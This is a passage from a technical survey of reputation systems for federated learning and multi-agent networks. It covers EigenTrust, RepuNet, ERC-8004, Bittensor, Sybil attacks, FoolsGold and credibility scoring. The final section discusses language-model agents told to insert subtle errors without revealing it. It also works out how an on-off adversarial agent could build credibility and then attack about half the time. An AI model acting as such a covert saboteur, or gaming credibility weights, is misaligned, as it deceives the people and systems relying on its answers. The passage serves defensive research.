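Here $t$ lists every peer's share of the total trust, $C$ is the table of all the $c_{ij}$, and $p$ gives each pre-trusted peer's share of the returned trust. A peer that has given no positive ratings passes all its trust to the pre-trusted peers.

The scaling in step 2 prevents an attacker from giving an accomplice an arbitrarily high rating, because each peer has only one unit of trust to distribute. Setting negative totals to zero limits badmouthing, since a peer can withhold its own trust from another but can't reduce the trust others give. But it also makes a peer with a terrible record look the same as a stranger.

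### Two colluders and two honest peers

In an example with four peers, A gives all its trust to B, and B gives 80% to A and 20% to X, which once sent B some good files. X and Y collude and rate only each other. The table shows each peer's percentage of the total trust, first with no pre-trusted peers and then with A pre-trusted and $a = 0.2$.

| Peer | Start | After 2 passes | After 20 passes | Final result with A pre-trusted |
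| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 25 | 20 | 3 | 41 |
| B | 25 | 20 | 3 | 33 |
| X | 25 | 30 | 47 | 15 |
| Y | 25 | 30 | 47 | 12 |

Without pre-trusted peers, X and Y keep all the trust that reaches them. The honest pair loses a fifth of its trust every two passes and ends up with none, although B gave X only a small part of its trust.

Pre-trusted peers drain the trap. On each pass, the colluders lose 20% of their trust to A. Their share settles where this loss balances what they receive. If honest peers pass a total of $F$ to a group that rates only itself, the group ends up with

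$$T=\frac{1-a}{a}\,F$$

In the example, $F$ is 20% of B's 33%, or about 6.6%, so the colluders get four times that, 26%. They still gain from colluding, because if X had given all its trust to A, X would have had under 7% and Y nothing. Raising $a$ to 0.5 cuts the colluders' share to 6%, but then A alone holds 62%, and most participants' ratings hardly matter.

### Pre-trusted peers as targets

The repair works only if A is honest. If an attacker takes over A and makes it give all its trust to X, A ends up with 20% of the trust, X with 44%, Y with 36% and B with nothing.

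More pre-trusted peers would reduce the damage from any one of them. Suppose there are $m$, and one joins a group that rates only itself. The group then holds at least $1/m$ of all trust, however honest peers rate it, because it receives $1/m$ of the trust that the algorithm returns to pre-trusted peers on each pass and gives none of its own trust to outsiders. Most of the paper's simulations use three pre-trusted peers, so capturing one in this way would give an attacker at least a third of all trust.

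Kamvar and colleagues stress that pre-trusted peers must not belong to a malicious group, and suggest choosing very few, such as the network's designers. A short list is easier to vet, but it makes each name more valuable to an attacker. They add that pre-trusted peers can stay anonymous. In their simulations, these peers rarely had the highest trust, so an attacker can't find them just by looking at the top scores.

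### Simulated collusion

In the simulations, peers chose download sources at random, with probability proportional to trust. 10% of the time, they chose a peer with zero trust so that newcomers could build a reputation. Attackers connected to the best-connected peers to receive more requests. Honest peers mistakenly sent a bad file 5% of the time.

When 40% of peers were malicious and rated only one another, 87% of downloads were fake without EigenTrust and about 10% with it. The attackers did no better than when they acted separately. Kamvar and colleagues confirm that collusion would have raised the attackers' trust a lot without pre-trusted peers.

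They also claim that the system works when up to 70% of peers collude, but this assumes that someone computes the trust scores correctly. In the network they describe, the peers compute the scores themselves. Several peers calculate each score and a majority vote settles disagreements, but they concede that a group with over 40% of the network could influence the result.

Attackers did better when they earned some trust by sending genuine files part of the time. In one test, 20 of 73 peers were malicious. They did the most damage when half the files they sent were genuine, and 28% of all downloads were then fake.

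In another test, some attackers, the spies, sent only genuine files and passed the trust they earned to partners who sent only fakes. With about 500 genuine uploads, the group got around 5,000 fakes into circulation, compared with 2,500 for the same number of genuine uploads when every attacker mixed good and bad files. This comparison overstates the benefit of using spies, because their test had 40 attackers among 103 peers instead of 20 among 73. But spies also never do anything an honest peer would mark down, an advantage these totals don't reflect. In federated learning, a spy would send good updates and lie only in its ratings, so a filter that inspects updates would have no basis for flagging it.

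EigenTrust also can't stop a peer that sends one virus in every hundred files, as the paper acknowledges, because the ninety-nine good ratings outweigh the bad one.

### RepuNet: neighbours' opinions in decentralised learning

*RepuNet* (Marroqui Penalva, Martínez Beltrán and colleagues, 2025) applies ratings to decentralised federated learning. Each node scores its neighbours on how similar their models are to its own, how much of the model they changed, how late their models arrive, and how many messages they send. The measures that deviate most from their past values get the most weight. In one test, when a neighbour began to attack, its similarity score fell from 0.82 to 0.42, and the weight of the similarity measure rose from 0.24 to 0.41.

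The node combines the result with past scores to get its own reputation value $R$ for the neighbour. It can then mix in the average of what other nodes report:

$$\tilde R=\eta R+(1-\eta)\,\text{mean}(\text{others' reports})$$

In typical settings it discards the models of neighbours below 0.6 and weights the rest by reputation.

An attacker who can change the model its node sends can presumably also change the scores it reports. This undermines the paper's argument that the reports are trustworthy because only nodes with an active reputation module can send them. If a fraction $b$ of the raters report zero for an honest node and the rest report $R$, its reputation falls to $R\,(1-(1-\eta)b)$.

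With $\eta = 0.5$ and ten nodes, three of them malicious, an honest node judging another honest node can receive reports from eight others, and three of those reports are false. If the judged node's true score is 0.9, it falls to 0.73 and the node stays in. If the node has unusual data and a true score of 0.7, its score falls to 0.57 and its neighbours discard its model. With six malicious nodes out of ten, the proportion in the paper's hardest test, even a score of 0.9 falls to 0.56.

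Marroqui Penalva and colleagues didn't test false ratings. They tested poisoned models, delays and floods of messages, and measured the model's quality by its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 at best. These are some of the results for poisoned models on MNIST:

| Attack | F1 without RepuNet | F1 with RepuNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% malicious, from round 7 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
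| 60% malicious, from round 7 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| 30% malicious, from round 1 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| 30% malicious, every second round | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The gains are probably smaller than they look. The scores with RepuNet are from round 8 and those without it are from round 11, so when the attack began in round 7, the undefended model had been under attack for three more rounds. The abstract also claims F1 scores above 95% for MNIST, but the scores for poisoned models range from 0.41 to 0.69. The intermittent attack did too little damage for any defence to show a benefit, but the researchers saw that attackers could quickly recover their influence between attacks.

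Even honest raters can fail to notice an attack. *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (2026) used the error rates of different detectors to simulate how reputations develop. With Multi-Krum as the detector, attackers' reputations fell to near zero. Under a scheme called AutoDFL, attackers who planted stealthy backdoors kept reputations of up to about 0.85 when clients held uneven data. Adding more raters wouldn't help if they all missed the same backdoor.

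### A ledger for ratings

Nodes that exchange ratings directly can send different ratings to different nodes. A distributed ledger, a record that many computers keep jointly, prevents this because every node reads the same entries. Von der Assen, Hunkeler and colleagues (2024), in *Reputation System based on Distributed Ledger to Secure Decentralized Federated Learning*, built a reputation system on such a ledger and, unusually, also attacked its ratings.

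Each node compares a neighbour's model with its own by cosine similarity and cubes the result, which widens the gap between good and mediocre matches. A similarity of 0.9 becomes 0.73, and 0.5 becomes 0.13. The node writes this rating to the ledger. A program on the ledger averages all the ratings of each node, counting only pairs that have exchanged models. If the averages vary by at least five percentage points, the program also penalises outliers by dividing the reputation of any node $z$ standard deviations from the median, with $z$ at least 1, by $(2z)^2$. Nodes then weight the models they receive by reputation.

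The experiments used ten nodes and MNIST. Accuracy stayed high, and was better than Krum's, when up to half of the nodes added heavy random noise to their models. Honest and malicious nodes formed two groups, each giving its own members high ratings. The malicious nodes rated one another even higher than the honest nodes rated one another, although they were not programmed to collude. Each group mostly averaged its own models, which protected the honest nodes without anyone having to identify the malicious group. However, one honest node had drifted halfway towards the malicious group, and the honest group partly accepted one attacker.

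In the attack on the ratings, two of the ten nodes began reporting random opinions in round five. The reputations of all nodes became unstable, but the system reduced those of the two attacking nodes to zero, and honest nodes stopped using the attacking nodes' models.

The paper calls random ratings badmouthing, but they are much easier to detect than a coordinated lie because a node that reports them disagrees with all its neighbours. The prototype detects dishonest nodes by comparing the two opinions in each pair. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so two honest nodes should agree about each other. The prototype suspects a node if its opinions differ too much, on average, from those of its neighbours.

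Now suppose two attackers send good models and rate every node truthfully except one victim, which they rate zero. Every truthful rating is 0.8.

- The victim's average falls from 0.8 to 0.62, which is 3.3 standard deviations below the median. The outlier penalty divides it by 44, leaving 0.014.
- The victim disagrees with two of its nine neighbours, and each attacker disagrees with only one. The check for liars therefore finds the victim twice as suspicious as either attacker.

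Averaging alone would have lowered the victim's reputation by less than a quarter. The defences against poisoning remove almost all of what remains. The honest node ends up with the worst record, as also happens with attackers who strike only when a chosen client is present. Von der Assen and colleagues didn't test this kind of targeted lie.

The ledger also adds delay and expense. Combining models took 0.47 seconds at best, compared with 0.33 for Krum and 0.03 for plain averaging. With a delay of 12 seconds between entries, as on the public blockchain Ethereum, combining them took 9 seconds. At prices from April 2024, one training run on Ethereum would have cost $13 with three nodes and $79 with ten. The cost rises roughly with the square of the number of nodes because every node rates every other. Nobody can secretly alter the recorded ratings, but the ledger doesn't guarantee that they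 were true when the nodes wrote them.

### Ratings for AI agents

A company's AI agent may soon hire another company's agent that it has never dealt with. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes a standard for this on Ethereum, with three public registries for agents' identities, feedback about them, and checks of their work. The standard leaves most of the logic to other software and lets developers choose how much security each task needs, whether it is ordering a pizza or making a medical diagnosis.

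According to RNWY, a vendor's guide to the standard, anyone except an agent's owner can leave feedback on the agent, and reviewers can later revoke what they wrote. Excluding the owner does little to stop one who opens a second account. The main protection is that a program requesting a summary of an agent's ratings must list the reviewers to count. The reader therefore needs a list of trustworthy reviewers, much as EigenTrust needs its pre-trusted peers, and gets no protection from listing everyone.

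The feedback recorded by mid-2026 suggests that this matters. On three blockchains that host the registries, most reviewers showed signs of belonging to coordinated groups of fake identities:

| Blockchain | Reviewers flagged as coordinated | Rated agents with no valid feedback once theirs is removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ethereum | 73.5% | 15.8% |
| BSC | 59.2% | 77.9% |
| Base | 90.6% | 86.8% |

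These figures are estimates, since a blockchain doesn't reveal who owns an account. The share of suspicious reviewers is a poor measure of the harm. Ethereum had a larger share than BSC, but most rated agents there also had feedback from other reviewers. On BSC, more than three quarters of rated agents had feedback only from suspicious reviewers, so filtering it out would leave them with none.

Another proposal from Ethereum replaces public scores with personal endorsements. An agent can vouch for another, and a verification procedure follows the paths of endorsements. An agent can also refuse to rely on another. The refusal overrides everyone else's endorsements, but only in that agent's own decisions, so badmouthing can't spread through refusals. Two colluders who endorse only each other gain no trust from an agent that has no path to either of them, though one careless endorsement can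 create such a path.

### Paying for a say

Bittensor is a network that pays for AI work in its own cryptocurrency. Miners do the work and validators score it, with each validator's scores weighted in proportion to its stake, the amount of currency that it and its backers have locked up. An attacker gains no influence by splitting a stake among many accounts, but a rich attacker can buy influence without having earned any reputation.

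To limit mutual promotion, the network caps each score at the highest level that validators with a majority of the stake support. If a validator with 10% of the stake gives a friend's miner 0.9 and all the others give it 0.1, the 0.9 counts as 0.1. A group with most of the stake can still promote any miner it chooses.

Rewarding validators for agreeing with the majority also lets a validator copy the scores that others have published and collect its reward without testing any miner, much as the ACE attacker predicts the average update instead of training. Bittensor counters this by having validators submit their scores in sealed form and reveal them later, so a copier sees only old scores. This works if the miners' quality changes in the meantime. If the same miners stay on top, the old scores are still nearly right, and a validator can still earn rewards by copying them.

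## Cheap identities: Sybils and fresh starts

In Bittensor, an attacker gains nothing by splitting its stake among many accounts. Most other schemes attach each weight to an identity, and one party can often have several identities. A limit on each client's weight therefore limits the attacker's total weight only if the attacker has one client. If there are 50 honest clients and every client has the same weight, an attacker holds about 2% of the total with one client and half with 50.

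An attacker sometimes needs only two accounts to poison a model. In *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) trained a digit classifier with ten honest clients, each holding images of a single digit. The attacker's clients held images of 1s labelled as 7s. With one such client, the final model classified 36% of 1s as 7s, and with two it classified 96% as 7s. Accuracy on the other digits fell only from 90.2% to 88.8%. Two clients were enough because only one honest client held any 1s, so the attacker had to outnumber only that client.

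### Douceur's argument

Douceur argued in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that, without a trusted authority, a large system can't prevent one party from appearing as many, except under unrealistic conditions. In his model, computers know one another only through messages. An identity is something that persists across messages, such as a cryptographic key, and anyone can generate as many keys as they like. Without an authority to consult, a computer can test a new identity directly or let identities it has already accepted vouch for it.

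A direct test has to demand something that one party couldn't do twice over, such as solving a puzzle within a minute. This has two weaknesses:

- **Unequal resources.** The puzzle has to be easy enough for the slowest honest phone. An attacker with a computer 100 times as fast can pass as 100 phones.
- **Tests at different times.** An attacker can solve the puzzle for one identity and then reuse the same computer for the next. If registration stays open for a day, even a single phone can register 1,440 identities, and the faster computer 144,000.

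Vouching doesn't stop an attacker from acquiring many identities. If a newcomer needs ten identities to vouch for it, an attacker with ten identities can vouch for any number of others. An attacker with a slow computer can also exploit honest participants that run their tests at different times, by passing one group's tests under one name and the next group's under another. With 1,000 honest participants and the same ten-voucher requirement, it can get 100 identities this way.

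Suppose a voting rule is safe as long as under a third of the identities are malicious, and each attacker can get ten. The rule is then safe only while attackers make up less than about 5% of the actual parties. (Douceur simply divides the third by ten, which gives 3.3%.)

The argument concerns large open systems, not groups like ten hospitals that have signed a contract with one another and know who their members are. A federated learning server is a kind of central authority, but it helps against Sybils only if it knows who is behind each account. Fung and colleagues assume that the attacker can get past any account checks by creating accounts or taking over honest ones.

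### Scores from a graph of ratings

Perhaps a system could tolerate fake accounts if it calculated reputations in a way that gave them no advantage. In 2005, Cheng and Friedman proved a limit on this for reputations computed from a graph, in which each participant is a point and each rating is an arrow with a number. The theorem uses two definitions:

- A rule is *symmetric* if it looks only at the pattern of ratings, so that renaming the participants doesn't change anyone's score.
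- A rule is *rank-sybilproof* if nobody can use fake accounts to catch up with or overtake a participant who was ahead of them.

By the theorem, no symmetric rule is rank-sybilproof except trivial ones, such as giving everyone the same score. According to Loiseau's lecture slides *Network Economics* (2016), this holds even if an attacker can add only one extra account.

An attacker with unlimited accounts can copy the whole graph by creating one fake account for every participant and having the fakes rate one another exactly as the originals do. Swapping the names of the originals and the copies would leave the graph unchanged, so a symmetric rule must give each copy the same score as its original. The attacker then controls an account that ties with the highest-scoring honest participant.

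The solution is to break the symmetry by measuring trust from a chosen starting node, as EigenTrust does with its pre-trusted peers. One such rule treats each rating as the capacity of a pipe from the rater to the participant rated, and scores each participant by the maximum flow that could reach it from the starting node.

In this example, a starting node S rates A at 5 and B at 3. A rates an honest participant H at 3 and the attacker M at 2, while B rates H at 2 and M at 1. The table compares maximum flow with a symmetric rule that adds up the ratings each account receives.

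| Account | Sum of ratings | Maximum flow from S |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 3 |
| H | 5 | 5 |
| M | 3 | 3 |
| Fake copy of A, in a separate copied graph | 5 | 0 |
| Fake account that M rates at 1,000 | 1,000 | 3 |

Everything that reaches M's fake accounts must pass through A's and B's ratings of M, which carry 3 in total. No fake account can therefore score more than 3, whatever the fakes claim about one another. The rule is *value-sybilproof*, meaning that no fake account can score higher than its creator could have scored alone.

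However, each of the fake accounts can score 3. If the server used these scores as weights, M's share would rise from 19% with no fakes to 72% with ten. In *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (2021), Stannat, Ileri and colleagues therefore judge a rule by comparing the total that an attacker's accounts receive with what the attacker earned through real work. Maximum flow fails their test because the total grows without limit as the attacker adds accounts. One repair is to calculate a single flow to all participants, so that they share the capacity. M and its fakes would then get at most 3 in total.

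Stannat and colleagues describe maximum flow as rank-sybilproof, but Loiseau says it isn't. A small example supports Loiseau. Suppose the starting node S rates M at 5 and W at 1, and M rates W at 5. W scores 6 and M scores 5. M then splits into two unconnected accounts, one that receives S's rating and one that rates W. This stops the flow through M to W, so W drops to 1 and M's first account ranks higher with 5. M could have done the same by withdrawing its rating of W. Loiseau lists another rule, PathRank, which ranks participants by the shortest path from the starting node, as proof against both kinds of gain. If W is closer to the starting node than M, W's shortest path can't go through M, so M can't make it longer.

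Measuring trust from a chosen starting node does not by itself stop Sybil attacks. Stannat and colleagues cite a result that an attacker can exploit personalised PageRank, which also measures trust this way, by adding one fake account and exchanging very high ratings with it. X and Y did much the same in the EigenTrust example. Stannat and colleagues also correct a 2011 proof by Seuken and Parkes, which concluded that Sybils could get unlimited work from others without doing any, under any rule that met three reasonable conditions. The attacker in that proof had done some work for an honest participant before adding the fake accounts. Seuken and Parkes accepted the correction. Whether a little real work can still bring an unlimited return depends on the rule.

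### Returning under a new name

An attacker with a bad record may need only one new identity to escape it. Switching identities this way is called whitewashing, and how well it works depends on the reputation newcomers start with.

Suppose the server again keeps a running average in which each new verdict counts for 10%, and uses reputation as the weight. The attacker attacks under a new name in every round. An honest newcomer gets a perfect verdict each time.

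| Starting reputation | Attacker's weight in every round | Rounds until an honest newcomer reaches 0.9 | Total weight the newcomer loses, in full-weight rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 16 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 21 | 9 |

If new names start with a reputation of 1.0, the reputation system provides no protection. Under a single name, the attacker's malicious updates would carry at most about a quarter of full weight on average, but under new names they always carry full weight. If new names start at 0.1, whitewashing rarely helps the attacker. An attacker with a reputation of 0.9 would have to get caught 21 times in a row before a new name had a higher reputation than the old one.

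This protection reduces the influence of honest newcomers. A phone that takes part in only five rounds has an average weight of 0.26, so a model meant for millions of occasional users would learn mainly from the regular ones. A low starting value also does little against an attacker with many accounts, since ten new accounts at 0.1 together weigh as much as one participant with a perfect record.

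OpenCLAW-Nexus starts new nodes at 0.5. The unreliable nodes in its tests ended below 0.5, so they would have gained by registering again as new nodes if nothing prevented it.

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied whether a cleverer convention could avoid this dilemma. In their model, players meet in random pairs and each chooses to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two cheats get nothing. A player who cheats a cooperator gets 2, and the victim loses 1. Everyone can see the history of every name, but anyone can take a new name for free.

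If names were permanent, players could cooperate with everyone except those who had just cheated, and nearly everyone would cooperate. If names are free, a player can cheat, collect the payoff of 2 and return as a newcomer. One solution is for newcomers to pay dues by cooperating with established players, who cheat them just often enough that players lose more by starting again than they gain by cheating. Friedman and Resnick mention real examples, such as eBay sellers who might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear, and online trading of playing cards, where newcomers had to send their card first.

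They prove that, in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no stable convention does significantly better than paying dues. It would be less wasteful to distrust newcomers only after a round in which somebody cheated, but in a large population somebody does so by mistake in almost every round. If a fraction $\alpha$ of players leaves in each round, the best achievable average payoff is about

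$$1-\frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}$$

compared with 1 under full cooperation. When a tenth of players leave each round, the loss is about 5%, and when a hundredth leave, it is 0.5%.

The loss is small because cheating once gains only 1 extra point, so small dues are enough to deter it. A backdoor that takes one round to plant may be worth far more to an attacker than a round of honest training. Deterring it would require correspondingly larger dues, which honest newcomers would also owe.

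### FoolsGold: lowering the weight of similar clients

Fung and colleagues tried to make Sybils useless without checking who is behind them. Sybils that plant the same backdoor all push the model in the same direction, so their updates should resemble one another more than honest updates do. FoolsGold, their defence, lowers the weight of clients that look alike. It needs no clean dataset and no estimate of the number of attackers. The server does the following in each round:

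1. It adds up all the updates that each client has sent so far.
2. It computes the cosine similarity between every two clients' totals, counting only the parameters that matter most to the model's output.
3. It notes each client's highest similarity to any other client. If client $i$'s highest value $v_i$ is lower than client $j$'s value $v_j$, the server multiplies $i$'s similarity to $j$ by $v_i/v_j$. This step, called pardoning, protects an honest client that happens to resemble a Sybil.
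4. It subtracts each client's highest remaining similarity from 1, then divides the results by the largest of them, so that at least one client gets a value of 1.
5. It turns each value $x$ into the weight $\ln\frac{x}{1-x}+0.5$, raising negative results to 0 and lowering results above 1 to 1.

The last step gives no weight to values below 0.38 and full weight to values above 0.62. Suppose two Sybils have a similarity of 0.95 with each other. One honest client holds data from the class under attack and has a similarity of 0.3 with the Sybils. All other similarities are 0.1.

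| Client | Highest similarity | After pardoning | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest, with data of the targeted class | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Other honest client | 0.10 | 0.03 | 1 |
| Each Sybil | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

Fung and colleagues tested FoolsGold on digits, faces, network traffic records and product reviews. It stopped most of the attacks, including one with 990 Sybils against ten honest clients. The last step was necessary for this result, because if each Sybil had kept even 1% of a full weight, the 990 together would have outweighed nine honest clients. Multi-Krum failed once more than a third of the clients were Sybils, even though the researchers gave it the exact number of Sybils. FoolsGold still worked with nine Sybils and ten honest clients.

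FoolsGold did worst against a single attacker, who has no accomplice to resemble. The same weakness let the *ACE* attacker through. Adding Multi-Krum, set to expect one attacker, stopped a lone attacker and a group of five Sybils at the same time. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) later tested FoolsGold on CIFAR-10 and found that it resisted Sybils much better than federated averaging did, which supports the original results against groups.

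### Sybils that don't look alike

Two Sybils can hide their similarity by adding opposite noise to the same malicious update $a$. One sends $a+\zeta$ and the other sends $a-\zeta$. The noise cancels in the sum, so the model still moves by $2a$. If $\zeta$ is as long as $a$ and at right angles to it, the two updates have a cosine similarity of zero.

This attack succeeded on MNIST when FoolsGold compared all parameters. The attacker can put the noise in parameters that hardly affect the result, such as those for the black edges of the images. The attack failed when the server compared only the most important parameters, under 10% of the total. When it compared only 1%, the model's accuracy began to fall because honest clients also appeared to collude. In deep networks, FoolsGold compares only the last layer, so an attacker could probably poison earlier layers and vary the updates to the last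 one.

Sybils can also compute their own similarity as the server would, send the malicious update only when that similarity is below a chosen threshold, and send noise otherwise. With 2 Sybils on MNIST, FoolsGold caught them at any threshold above 0.27. At a threshold of 0.01, they escaped detection but attacked so rarely that an attacker would need at least ten Sybils for every honest client with opposing data. That requirement is a real obstacle only if identities are hard to obtain. Fung and colleagues concede that an attacker with enough Sybils can get through, though it would have to guess the right threshold and number.

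### Honest clients that do look alike

FoolsGold assumes that honest clients hold different data. Fung and colleagues varied how much data the clients had in common, and the attack still succeeded less than 1% of the time even when every honest client drew from the same mixture. They explain that random sampling keeps honest updates different enough. But the attack's success rate doesn't show how much weight the honest clients kept. In a test on network traffic, FoolsGold penalised an honest client as if it were colluding with the attacker.

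Adding up past updates makes such errors more likely. Suppose two honest clients have the same kind of data and their updates have a similarity of 0.1 in any one round. If the direction their updates share stays the same, the random parts average out and the similarity of their totals rises to 0.92 after 100 rounds. Fung and colleagues left this history out of most of their experiments, apparently including those with shared data, but they found that FoolsGold needed it to stop Sybils whose updates varied a lot from round to round.

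Suppose nine honest clients have a similarity of 0.92 with one another, and a tenth client has a similarity of 0.80 with each of them. Pardoning lowers the tenth client's value to 0.70. Subtracting from 1 gives 0.30 for the tenth client and 0.08 for the others, and division then raises the others to 0.26. That is below 0.38, so all nine get zero weight and the tenth alone decides the result. A malicious client could therefore control the model with a single account that differs slightly from the rest.

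Krum would tend to make the opposite mistake and drop the unusual client. There is no way to tell which mistake a server risks without knowing how similar its honest clients are.

### Making identities costly

The alternative is to make each extra identity harder to obtain. The methods differ in what an attacker needs to obtain one and in whom the operator has to trust.

| Method | What 1,000 identities require | Whom the operator must trust |
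| --- | --- | --- |
| Puzzle at registration | Computing time | Nobody |
| Entry fee | 1,000 payments | Whoever collects the fees |
| Deposit | 1,000 deposits, refundable if nobody detects the attack | Whoever judges misbehaviour |
| Attested device | 1,000 genuine devices | The manufacturer |
| One certificate per person | 1,000 people who lend their certificates | Whoever checks that people are different |

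Traupman mentions requiring computation or CAPTCHAs as ways to stop programs from automatically registering hundreds of accounts. If users face these measures only when they register, both have the weaknesses that Douceur described.

Friedman and Resnick show that a fee can fail when some participants are much richer than others. If players stay for ten rounds on average, honest play is worth about 10 points to each. Suppose a fee of 1 costs a poor player 1 point but a rich player only 0.01. The fee would have to be 100 to cancel out a rich player's 1-point gain from cheating, but that is ten times what the game is worth to a poor player. Poor players would accept a fee of at most 10, which costs a rich cheat only 0.1 points.

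A deposit is fairer because honest participants get it back, but it requires a way to decide who loses it. The filter described earlier wrongly flags honest clients in 20% of rounds. If it were used for this, an honest client would lose its deposit after five rounds on average, while an attacker that passes the filter would keep its deposit.

With attestation, a chip in the device signs a statement that the device is genuine, so the number of identities can't exceed the number of devices. If there are 10,000 honest clients with equal weights, an attacker needs 1,111 phones for a tenth of the total weight. These would cost about $28,000 at the $25 per phone that Shejwalkar and colleagues assume. Attestation doesn't help if the attacker takes over honest users' phones. Fung and colleagues point out that secure hardware also can't prevent poisoning through the training data.

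A system may depend on an authority even if its designers never chose one. Douceur describes a storage network that identified computers partly by their internet addresses, and so relied on the organisation that allocates those addresses. A privacy feature proposed for a new version of the internet protocol would have weakened this means of identification, although the feature was unrelated to the storage network.

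Only a trusted authority that gives each participant exactly one identity could eliminate Sybils. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that this was the most common proposal, but that the authority still has to ensure that nobody gets two identities. Ford and Strauss proposed doing this at "pseudonym parties", where people show up in person and each gets one online persona, an early form of what is now called proof of personhood. The parties would presumably have to happen at the same time, or one person could attend several.

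Such a check need not link a person's online identity to their real one. Friedman and Resnick describe a certificate that a person can get only once for each community. The person creates a new key, disguises it mathematically and sends it to a certifier, signed with their real identity. The certifier checks that the person hasn't already requested one for that community, then signs the disguised key without seeing the original. When the person removes the disguise, they have a valid certificate that the certifier can't link to them, unless they start using it so soon that the timing reveals the connection.

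This stops whitewashing as well as Sybils, and newcomers can start with a good reputation because nobody can be a newcomer twice. One person can still pay others to lend their certificates. The system also prevents people from starting again if they lose their key or an attacker ruins their reputation with false ratings.

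## Credibility weights among language-model agents

A group of language-model agents still has to combine several answers into one, even if every agent belongs to a different, verified owner. Four methods are common, and each can use weights.

| Method | How the group gets its answer | Where a weight enters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vote | The most frequent answer wins | Each vote counts in proportion to its weight |
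| Similarity | A program turns the answers into vectors and picks the one closest to their average | The average becomes a weighted average |
| Debate | Agents read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds | Each message carries a label with its author's score |
| Coordinator | Another language model reads the drafts and writes the final answer | The coordinator reads each author's score |

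Designers weigh the agents because a plain vote fails when half of them or more push the same wrong answer.

The easiest weight to obtain is an agent's confidence in its own answer, which is self-reported, like a client's data size. If two attackers report 100% confidence and three honest agents report 60%, the attackers win the weighted vote by 2.0 to 1.8. In *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025) similarly object that a scheme by Yang and colleagues, in which agents check their own errors before a weighted vote, assumes that the agents cooperate.

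### Learning credibility from past answers

Ebrahimi and colleagues' own system gives each agent a credibility score between 0 and 1, which starts at a default such as 0.5. For each question, it does the following:

1. Each agent drafts an answer. In some set-ups the agents then exchange messages and revise their drafts.
2. The system combines the answers using the current scores, either by similarity or through a coordinator that it assumes is trustworthy.
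3. A judge, usually another language model, gives the final answer a reward $r$ between −1 (bad) and 1 (good).
4. The system works out each agent's contribution $c_i$. If the agents didn't communicate, this is the Shapley value, the average amount the agent's answer adds to the reward. If they did, the system would have to rerun the discussion for every subset of agents, so the judge instead reads the log and estimates each agent's share.
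5. The system updates each credibility score $C_i$, with a learning rate $\eta$:

$$C_i' = C_i\,(1+\eta\, c_i\, r)$$

As printed, the formula would lower the score of every agent that contributed anything to a wrong answer. The paper's two worked examples instead fit a rule that replaces $c_i$ with $c_i - 1/N$, where $N$ is the number of agents in the team, with $\eta$ of about 0.1. Under that rule, an agent loses credibility if it contributed more than an equal share to a wrong answer and gains some if it contributed less.

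In one of the examples, the correct answer was B and the team answered C:

| Agent | Its answers during the discussion | Share of the blame | Credibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | D, then B, finally A | 0% | 0.484 → 0.494 |
| 2 | B at first, later A | 0% | 0.361 → 0.369 |
| 3 | B for the first half, then no longer B | 40% | 0.403 → 0.395 |
| 4 | B, then A and C by turns | 40% | 0.456 → 0.447 |
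| 5 | C throughout | 20% | 0.514 → 0.514 |

Agent 5 gave the wrong answer throughout, but it received only an equal share of the blame and kept the highest score in the team. The paper presents the outcome as a success because the two honest agents were not penalised.

The scores are also close together. The three lowest add up to 1.2 and the two highest to 1.0, so if the three least credible agents agreed on a false answer, a weighted vote would still follow them. (A coordinator might not, since it doesn't have to add anything up.)

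### Three adversaries out of five

In the main tests, three of the five agents had instructions to insert subtle errors without revealing that they were doing so. All the agents in a team ran the same small model, and GPT-4o mini was the judge. The tasks were school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice mathematics and statistics (MMLU-MS), harder mathematics (MATH) and open-ended search questions (ResearchQA). The table shows percentage accuracy when agents communicated over six randomly chosen links, with the gain over the same coordinator without scores in brackets.

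| Model | GSM8K | MMLU-MS | MATH | ResearchQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 47.5 (+8) | 35.5 (+15) | 40.0 (+7) | 52.0 (+51) |
| Mistral (7B) | 12.0 (+6) | 21.0 (+9) | 11.5 (+5.5) | 86.0 (+14) |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 75.5 (+10.5) | 43.0 (+25.5) | 65.0 (+9) | 59.0 (+17) |

Credibility scores helped in every condition tested. The 51-point gain on ResearchQA is odd, because it means the coordinator without scores got 1%, which looks more like a malfunction than the effect of three lying agents. When the agents didn't communicate, the gains were only about 2 to 6 points.

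Ebrahimi and colleagues also varied the number of adversaries from one to four. On MMLU-MS, accuracy with credibility scores stayed around 31%, while the coordinator without them never got above 24%. Guessing gets 25% on these four-option questions, so the scored system was only about six points above chance. In a test with one honest agent and four adversaries in a chain, the scored system again did best. But only its chain was sorted by credibility, so the order of the agents may explain some of the lead.

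A plain majority vote did better than credibility scores on GSM8K and came second on MMLU-MS, even though most of the voters were adversaries. This happened because some adversaries switched to the correct answer during the discussion, perhaps persuaded by the honest agents. A real attacker would presumably be harder to persuade, and Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that their adversaries were artificial.

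The experiments didn't test agents that behave well at first. Under the rule that fits the paper's examples, the score of an agent that gets 40% of the credit or blame in a team of five changes by 2% per question. The agent could raise its score from 0.5 to 1.0 with 35 good answers, and 34 bad ones would bring it back down. An on-off attacker could therefore spend about half its time attacking.

### Where the reward comes from

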